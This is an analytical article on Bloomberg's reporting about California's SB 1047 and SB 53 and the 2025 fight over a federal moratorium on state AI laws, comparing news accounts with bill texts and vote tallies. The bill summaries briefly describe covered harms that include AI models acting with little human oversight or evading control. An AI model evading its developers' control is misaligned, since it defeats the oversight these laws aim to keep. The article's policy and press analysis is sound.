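# Bloomberg's reporting on AI safety legislation, from California's SB 1047 to the federal preemption debate

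## Bloomberg's newsrooms and what SB 1047 would have required

Bloomberg, the financial data and news company that Michael Bloomberg founded and owns, has reported since 2024 on American attempts to write safety rules for the most capable AI models. Legislators call these frontier models and usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In 2025 Wiener followed it with SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. By then Congress and the White House were also debating whether states should make such rules at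 all.

Bloomberg is a useful source on AI safety legislation because it has reporters near both the companies and the lawmakers. Its San Francisco technology staff cover the companies and obtained the letter in which OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Another reporter followed the bill in Sacramento, and others work in Washington. However, most of the coverage requires a subscription, and a few sentences about a 26-page bill will omit details and sometimes contain errors.

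### Four outlets

Bloomberg News is Bloomberg's general news service and writes mainly for people in business and finance. Bloomberg Media's *Our universe* reports more than 3,000 news professionals and analysts in over 120 bureaus. Shirin Ghaffary in San Francisco has the confirmed byline on its SB 1047 stories. She mostly covers the bill as company news, reporting on who opposes it, who has hired lobbyists, and what OpenAI might do about its offices.

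Bloomberg Government's customers are professionals who influence public policy or do business with the federal government, according to its *Request a Demo*. Bloomberg Government also advertises bill tracking and reporters in state capitols. Such readers want to know whether a bill will pass, so the stories open with its chances. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026), for example, begins with the long odds against a federal AI standard and the crowded congressional calendar.

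Bloomberg Law sells news and research tools to lawyers. It belongs to Bloomberg Industry Group, which National Law Review's *Bloomberg Law* describes as an affiliate of the parent company. Titus Wu covered SB 1047 for Bloomberg Law from Sacramento. Wu's June 2024 article, *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, spends more time on legal mechanics than Ghaffary's stories do. For example, it discusses whether a developer could honestly swear, before training a model, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities.

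Bloomberg Opinion runs apart from the newsrooms and publishes both signed columns and unsigned editorials. When Michael Bloomberg, who owns the company, ran for president in 2019, editor-in-chief John Micklethwait wrote in a memo to staff that "our editorials have reflected his views". Axios' *Bloomberg News outlines how it will cover Mike Bloomberg's candidacy* (2019) includes the full memo. Micklethwait suspended the editorials for the campaign, but the columnists, who produced most of the section, would continue to speak for themselves. The memo is old, but it is a reason to read an unsigned Bloomberg editorial on AI regulation as probably closer to the owner's opinion than a column is, and to treat neither as reporting.

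### Who can read what

The services share articles freely. Bloomberg Government and Bloomberg Law both published *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) at 9:00 UTC on 27 August. Bloomberg Law also runs Bloomberg News stories, but non-subscribers can usually read only the opening. For them, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) breaks off in its second paragraph, halfway through OpenAI's point about American competitiveness. Wu's June article is one exception and can be read in full without a subscription.

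Readers usually get around Bloomberg's paywall by finding a licensed copy in another publication. Bloomberg gave newspapers its articles for free in the 1990s and later built a business on selling them, according to Roush's *How Bloomberg sells its content to other media* (2015). Bloomberg Media now supplies publishers, broadcasters and other companies in more than 130 countries. Of these, *Fortune* is the most useful for AI legislation. It prints Ghaffary's stories under a joint byline with Bloomberg, and its author page, *Shirin Ghaffary*, lists stories from as late as August 2026.

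Copies can preserve different versions of a story, though. An insurance-technology site carries an early version of Bloomberg's article on OpenAI's letter, *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, in which Wiener's office had no comment. The copy from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), is a later version with several paragraphs of Wiener's reply. A reader who finds only the early version gets OpenAI's case at length and very little of Wiener's response.

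The newsrooms also reported different counts for the Assembly's vote on SB 1047. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) both gave it as 41 to 9, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave it as 41 to 7.

### The final text of SB 1047

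The version that went to Newsom is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It applied to "covered models", and until 2027 a newly trained model had to meet two tests to be one:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations, meaning the elementary calculations a computer performs.
- That computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The bill would also have applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year from 2027, and the dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation.

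A developer that spent $120 million on computing to train a new model would have met SB 1047's cost threshold, but the bill would have covered it only if the training also used more than 10^26 operations, in other words, if the developer paid less than $1.20 per 10^18 operations. A developer that spent $90 million would not have been covered, however many operations it ran, and neither would one that spent $2 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model.

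By the same arithmetic, the $10 million figure for fine-tuning was less strict than it sounds. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so a company could have spent $20 million on fine-tuning without becoming a regulated developer. The $10 million figure would have determined who was regulated only at prices below about 33 cents per 10^18 operations.

The bill would have required a covered developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Reasonable care is the standard used in negligence law. A developer would not have had to guarantee safety, and a court would have judged whether its precautions were good enough. The bill listed the factors relevant to that judgment: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared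 with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Critical harm had a narrow definition:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
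- other grave harms of comparable severity

The $500 million test applied to cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, not to weapons. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. It had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and give the state attorney general access to the full text. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records of the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release. The developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. From 1 January 2026, it also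 had to hire an outside auditor every year.

The whistleblower clauses would have barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. They would have protected employees who warned about dangerous models, even if the employer had broken no law or the model was too small to fall under the rest of the bill. The clauses counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees.

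The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. Civil penalties against a developer under the safety provisions were available only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and for later violations at 30 percent. For the developer that spent $120 million on that computing, the caps would be $12 million and $36 million.

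Official analyses from earlier in 2024 describe a different version of the bill, so they are a poor check on coverage from August. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 April, covers the text of 20 March. That text had no $100 million test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model likely to perform about as well. Developers would have had to certify a model's safety, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Amendments in August removed both the perjury penalty and the division. The bill also gained a requirement for outside audits, which a California Assembly committee proposed to start in 2028. The marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows that a later amendment moved the start to 2026.

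### Bloomberg's summary against the text

Ghaffary's story of 28 August, which *Fortune* carried in full, gets the bill's outline right but is less reliable on the details. The bill did require reasonable care, protect whistleblowers and let the attorney general sue.

The smallest problem is that Ghaffary quotes the phrase "severe harm", which does not appear in the bill. The bill's term is "critical harm". The phrase remained in the next day's update, Bloomberg Law's *California Passes AI Safety Bill That Divided Tech Leaders* (2024). Ghaffary's article on the OpenAI letter, a week earlier, had used the correct term. Both articles also mention the $500 million without tying it to cyberattacks or autonomous conduct, which makes the bill appear to cover any sufficiently expensive accident.

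Ghaffary wrote that companies would have to take precautions such as a "kill switch" to turn off their technology at any time. The nickname is fair, and the Senate committee had also used it for the March version. But under the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. A company that had released a model for anyone to download would not have needed the ability to switch off copies on other people's machines. That limit matters to one of the main complaints about the bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment analysis that does state the limit, recounts the argument of Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that programmers would avoid building on open models that a shutdown could disable. A reader who knew only the term "kill switch" would find Li's objection stronger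 than it was under the final wording.

Ghaffary wrote that the bill called for developers to submit their models to "third-party testing," which is wrong. Under the bill, developers would have tested their own models. An outside auditor would have checked once a year whether the developer had complied with the law, including by assessing its internal controls, and reported any violations. The audit clause did not require the auditor to test a model. Perhaps the phrase came from the requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, but the bill did not oblige anyone to do so. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, correctly reported that the companies themselves would have to test. The distinction matters to a reader weighing the industry's claim of overreach, because having an independent laboratory examine each model would be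 a much heavier requirement than a yearly compliance audit.

Ghaffary repeated Wiener's shorthand that the bill applied to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. This omits the computing thresholds, as does the CalMatters summary. The earlier OpenAI article's description of models "above a specific size and cost threshold" was vaguer but more accurate. Ghaffary also wrote that the state could sue companies that did not comply. That is true, but the *Los Angeles Times* described the penalties more precisely by mentioning harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

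### Preemption

A short clause of SB 1047 provided that it would yield to federal law. The overriding of state law by federal law is called preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. In 2025, the Senate considered a five-year ban on state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cited a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the ban would have blocked at least 200 of these laws, from prohibitions on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars. Preemption can also replace state rules with federal ones. Wiener said in 2024 that he would welcome a federal law overriding SB 1047, provided it was strong.

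## Reporting on the fight over SB 1047, June to September 2024

The California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, and most of the fight over the bill came afterwards. Bloomberg's reporters covered that fight from the startups' campaign in June to the final votes at the end of August.

### Startups join the opposition

Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February. On 7 June, Wu reported for Bloomberg Law that startups and their investors were now joining them. Critics included partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and developers from "Effective Accelerationism", a movement whose followers think AI should be neither feared nor regulated. Wu also explained why Wiener could not ignore them. Bay Area companies had raised more than $27 billion the year before, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups. Newsom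 had recently signaled that he would veto anything that overregulated AI. Wiener also hoped to succeed Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, as a member of Congress for San Francisco.

One complaint was that the June version required developers to sign a statement on hazardous capabilities before training, under penalty of perjury. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, pointed out that perjury normally concerns statements about the past. He said a developer could not know how a judge and jury would see the same risk ten years later, with no case law to go by. Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with Wiener, replied that the attorney general had so little capacity that only extraordinary cases would reach court. That may well have been true, but it doesn't address Lengerich's worry about what a developer could honestly sign.

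The other complaint was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, argued in an open letter that developers would bear some responsibility for what other people built with their models. If Meta stopped releasing models for that reason, startups that could not afford to train their own would have nothing to build on. Fei-Fei Li called the bill "troubling" on similar grounds, and Wu noted that Li's institute at Stanford receives money from Google and IBM. Wiener promised that developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, and that the shutdown requirement would not apply to open models.

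Wu's story contains little about the big companies' own lobbying. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, published in August, covers it better. Meta had written to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage it from releasing open models like Llama. Google told lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 founders signed a letter circulated by Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. They warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener disputed this. The criminal penalty was for lying to the state about a model, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury.

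The Markup also reported that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, expected foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, to overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. The bill never became law, but Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had taken the lead by late 2025.

### What the August amendments removed

In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments that answered several of these complaints. The successive official summaries on CalMatters' bill page show the main changes:

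- The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, took over some of the work of the abolished Frontier Model Division, and a Board of Frontier Models remained.
- Developers would send the attorney general a statement of compliance, no longer under penalty of perjury.
- The ban on releasing a dangerous model now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The earlier wording was "can cause or enable".
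- The state would no longer commission CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. A consortium would draw up a plan for one, and only if a budget act provided the money.

The duty on developers also changed, from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking reasonable care. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus wrote that he thought this made the bill significantly weaker. He quoted a summary by the ethicist Carissa Véliz, which said the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) also reported this limit on lawsuits and attributed the idea to Anthropic.

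This was an overstatement. The final text still allowed penalties where a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety, and the attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the attorney general could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* quotes the letter at length.

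Anthropic had earlier offered to support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division. After the amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". He liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety protocol and be honest with the public about it, since some developers had no protocol or were vague about theirs. The bill also let each company decide the details of its protocol. But Amodei thought the rules for auditors were ambiguous, the deadline for reporting incidents was too short and the whistleblower protections were open to abuse.

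Other outlets were slow to report Anthropic's new position. Silicon Republic listed it among the bill's opponents on 22 August, a day after Amodei's letter. Ghaffary's OpenAI story was more accurate, but mentioned only Anthropic's earlier, conditional offer of support. Her story the following week described the company as cautiously in favor.

The bill kept most of its support after the amendments. Kagan told CalMatters that losing the division weakened the bill, but still wanted it to pass. The amendments did not win over many opponents, and Pelosi and OpenAI both came out against the bill afterward.

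### OpenAI's letter and its offices

Ghaffary's story of 21 August was the most consequential of Bloomberg's reports on the bill. It revealed, based on a letter that is now public, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047. It also suggested, based on one anonymous source, that the bill was already affecting the company's plans in San Francisco.

Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter to Wiener. Bloomberg News described it as "obtained", but OpenAI also emailed it to the payments news site PYMNTS, according to the site's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

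In the letter, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because they are matters of national security and the expertise is in federal agencies. SB 1047 would give the work to California's attorney general and a new state board. OpenAI argued that experts are scarce, so states competing for them would leave every agency weaker. On the economy, Kwon quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Kwon also listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported and suggested that states concentrate on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

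Ghaffary summarized most of this fairly and quoted Kwon's strongest passage, on engineers and entrepreneurs leaving the state. However, she misapplied a quotation in her second paragraph, writing that OpenAI feared the bill could have "broad and significant" implications for American competitiveness and national security. In the letter, that phrase describes the implications of AI itself, which Kwon gave as the reason for regulating it federally. OpenAI did think the bill would slow innovation, so the general impression is right, but the quotation doesn't support it. The error matters more because readers without a Bloomberg Law subscription can see little beyond that paragraph.

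Ghaffary also left out two passages that make OpenAI sound less hostile. Kwon wrote that the company supported "the intent behind some of [the bill's] provisions" and that states had a role in regulating AI.

Wiener replied, in the updated version of the story that NDTV carried, that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision in the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon objected to the state enforcing safety protocols and to the new board, both provisions of the bill, but in the letter he did not criticize the thresholds, the standard of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the audits or the whistleblower protections. If OpenAI thought any of these were unworkable, the letter was an obvious place to say so.

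Silicon Republic quoted a passage, missing from NDTV's copy, in which Wiener went further and claimed that OpenAI acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Neither word appears in the letter, and its support for the intent of some provisions is a much weaker statement.

Wiener also told Bloomberg that the argument about talent leaving "makes no sense", because the law would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. This is a good argument against the threat of relocation, since a company that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would have had the same duties as before. It is less effective against the other possibility Lofgren raised, that a company might stay where it was and withhold a model from Californians. Wiener answered that kind of warning by telling an audience at Y Combinator that people in tech had also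 predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that it had not happened.

Wiener and OpenAI both preferred federal rules. But Wiener did not expect Congress to act, and pointed out that Californians would have no data privacy law if the state had waited for it.

Ghaffary reported that OpenAI had put conversations about expanding its San Francisco offices on hold because of uncertainty about regulation in California, according to a person familiar with the company's real estate plans. Pausing talks about expansion is less drastic than canceling a lease or planning to leave, and Ghaffary did not report that SB 1047 alone had caused the pause. Her source would probably know that the talks had stopped, but might know less about why.

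The timing is another reason for caution, because the claim appeared on the day that OpenAI warned of companies leaving and made that warning more credible. Kwon wrote nothing about offices, though a real example would have supported the warning. Other outlets did not strengthen the evidence. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* attributed the pause to "sources", in the plural, but added none. Ghaffary's story a week later left the claim out. The claim still rests on a single-source report, which does not prove that SB 1047 was driving OpenAI out of California.

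### Lobbying and the votes

By the time the Assembly voted on 28 August, the industry had split. CalMatters listed Google, Meta, OpenAI and Y Combinator among the bill's opponents. Andreessen Horowitz and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California had asked Newsom to veto it.

Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, and Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI, had just come out in favor of it too. Musk called the decision "a tough call" but thought California "should probably pass" the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it with less hesitation. Bengio told reporters that companies racing for market share could not be left to "grade their own homework". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, supported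 the bill partly for its whistleblower protections.

Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. This was useful because it showed that the opponents were doing more than writing public letters. But she didn't say how much they spent, and a registration doesn't show whether it was a few thousand dollars or a few million. She also didn't report whether the bill's supporters had lobbyists. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

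The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). None of the news reports gave that count, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gave a different one in its announcement, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

| Source | For | Against | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | 41 | 7 | 48 |
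| Ghaffary, for Bloomberg News | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| CalMatters | 48 | 15 | 63 |
| Senator Scott Wiener's office | 49 | 15 | 64 |
| California State Assembly | 48 | 16 | 64 |

These figures were most likely taken while the count was still changing. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, so both Bloomberg figures look like tallies from the moment SB 1047 had just enough support, before other members added their votes. Wiener's figure would match the official one if a single member switched from yes to no. The journal shows members changing their votes on other bills that day, with the chamber's permission, but it lists no such change for SB 1047, so this is an inference.

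The timing only partly excuses Bloomberg's figures. The Assembly voted between 3:33 and 3:48 p.m. *Fortune*'s copy of Ghaffary's story is from about an hour and a half later, and Bloomberg Law was still using its count late the next morning. The mistake made it look as if the bill had barely passed, when it had seven votes to spare. However, even the official count was below the 54 Assembly votes needed to override a veto.

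The Senate approved the amended bill on 29 August by 29 votes to 9, according to both Bloomberg Law and Senator Scott Wiener's office's announcement, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Bloomberg Law reported that lawmakers had largely supported the bill throughout the session. That is fair, but the number of senators voting against it had risen from one to nine since May.

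### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. West Hawaii Today published a detailed account, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), which may well be a Bloomberg story. Several paragraphs match Ghaffary's August article almost word for word, including the phrase "severe harm" and the mistaken reference to third-party testing. But the story has no Bloomberg byline, and shared wording is not enough to attribute it.

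Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and ignored what people used them for. The bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so he argued that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He pointed to bills he had signed on specific known risks, such as deepfakes, as a better approach.

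The objection about use is stronger for some harms than for others. If the concern is AI that unfairly rejects job applicants, it makes sense to regulate employers who use AI for hiring. But SB 1047 was about harms like helping someone make a biological weapon. A general chatbot could do that without being deployed in a high-risk setting, so a law based on intended use could miss the danger. Still, Newsom was right that the bill's duties would have applied to a large model even if its developer sold it only for routine work.

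In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor had contradicted himself by arguing that the bill went too far and not far enough, and that the risks were urgent but called for caution. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement shows that experts took the risks seriously, but it is not itself evidence of how large the risks were. Wiener's complaint about the timing is harder to dismiss. He wrote that he would have welcomed the governor's input during the session, when he could still have changed the text.

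Wiener also warned that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only voluntary commitments. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy tech industry. The companies lobbied, but the reporting does not show that they changed Newsom's mind. In May, three months before OpenAI's letter, he was already warning that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by overregulating.

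Kohler and Klaus (2024) concluded in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill had exposed divisions within the AI community and that supporters of regulation could tailor their next attempts accordingly. Newsom had already chosen some of the people who would shape the next attempt. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that several academics, including Li, who had opposed SB 1047, would lead a study of the risks of leading models. This became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose task, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), was to design a framework for regulating the same kind of models.

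## Reporting in 2025: California's SB 53 and the defeated ban on state AI laws

While Newsom's working group was preparing its report, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Their moratorium failed in the Senate on 1 July 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, went through the California legislature that summer, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Bloomberg Law and Bloomberg Government covered both measures, but non-subscribers can read only the openings of their stories.

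### How the moratorium would have worked

House Republicans put the moratorium in President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a category that includes software for scoring loan or job applicants.

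The ban had exceptions, which Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported it, describe in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology doing the same job. For example, a state could have punished a lender for discrimination, but could not have required bias tests only from lenders that used AI. House Republicans also exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. None of these exceptions would have covered SB 53, which applies specifically to AI models and has civil penalties.

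Putting the moratorium in the budget bill was convenient because the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, not the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. However, the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Senators later tied the moratorium to federal funding, according to the Associated Press' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). This gave it a more obvious connection to the budget. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Public Citizen complained that states would have to choose between protecting residents and "providing broadband access".

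Reports disagree about the length of the ban that the Senate rejected. Bloomberg Government called it a five-year ban, but Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) gave ten years. The shorter figure probably comes from a last-minute compromise. Gross (2025) reports in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had proposed a pared-down version. By the end of 30 June, Blackburn had abandoned it and was sponsoring an amendment to delete the whole provision.

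The Senate adopted that amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described this as a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and for two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. It also reported that the moratorium had been the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

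### The argument over conflicting state rules

Supporters of the ban argued that companies working nationwide would face conflicting state rules, and that startups would find it hardest to comply. Frazier and Thierer pointed out that American legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. That figure overstates the burden, since most bills never become law. But even two state safety laws with different reporting rules would mean extra work for a small developer.

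Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. But the European Union has its own AI law, so the comparison is a good argument for a federal law. The moratorium did not include one.

Opponents objected mainly to this gap. In an op-ed, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave neither state action nor a national policy. Frazier and Thierer replied that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still apply, and that Congress had limited state taxes on internet access in 1998 without creating a new regulator. This is a reasonable answer for a harm like discrimination, which is illegal whatever tool a company uses, but it is less convincing for catastrophic risks. Product law lets a victim sue after an accident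 but does not require a developer to publish its plans for preventing one.

Some of the opposition to the moratorium came from Republicans. On 3 June, Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reported that state lawmakers from Texas, Virginia and Utah were fighting it. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democratic delegate from Virginia, called it "reckless and irresponsible" and argued that some matters would always interest states more than the federal government. With Texas and Utah involved, it was harder to present the dispute as California against the rest of the country.

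The 99-to-1 vote probably exaggerates the Senate's support for state regulation. Blackburn wanted to keep Tennessee's law protecting artists from AI imitations of their voices, but in May she had objected only to a moratorium that came before a federal law. Bloomberg Government was therefore right to report on 2 July that state lawmakers were preparing for another attempt at a moratorium and that the technology industry would probably keep lobbying.

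Public Citizen, whose count of at least 200 laws that would be blocked appeared in that story, was campaigning against the moratorium and called the Senate text "a Big Tech immunity bill". The number would have depended on how courts interpreted "regulating", which the bill did not define. Some of the deepfake bans in the count might have survived if they carried criminal penalties.

### SB 53 in the legislature

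On 9 July, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) presented SB 53 as Wiener's second attempt. The bill would require companies above a computing threshold to publish their safety protocols and report "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of sensitive technical details. A week later, the Assembly's privacy committee added third-party audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them.

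The bill was never stronger than in July. Bloomberg Government reported on 27 August that Wiener was negotiating with technology companies before an Appropriations Committee vote that could have killed it. The committee approved the bill with amendments two days later, and Wiener made larger changes on 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists them, including these:

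- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The strictest duties now applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- Some incidents became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

The last change narrowed when developers must report the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief who controls the weights can train away the model's safeguards. Under the final text, a developer has to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury, when a warning may be too late. Bloomberg's July example of theft therefore no longer fits the law.

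It is unclear who asked for which amendment. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. When the Public Press asked about individual edits, his staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate approved the amended bill the next day by 29 to 8. Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) reported the final passage but said the bill would protect "workers and contractors" who blew the whistle. Legislators had removed contractors from that protection eight days earlier. A California Assembly analysis from July describes protection for contractors, so Bloomberg had probably reused its description of the earlier version. Bloomberg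 Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) repeated the mistake after the signing. The error matters because developers often hire outsiders to test their models or audit their practices, and these people might be the first to notice a danger.

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer" that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. The final text of SB 53 also counts the computing a developer uses to fine-tune the model. Companies above the revenue threshold are "large frontier developers" and have more duties. The Public Press counted only five in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

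A large developer must publish a safety protocol, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, explaining how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, secures its model weights and decides whether to release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

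The law does not set a minimum standard for the protocol. The state can penalize a company for breaking its promises, so a cautious company that makes detailed ones is more exposed to penalties than a company that promises little. A developer can also weaken its protocol, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore depends on customers, journalists and legislators to notice a poor protocol and object.

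When it releases a new model, a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic information, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Release-day reports alone would come too late to cover these risks, since a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

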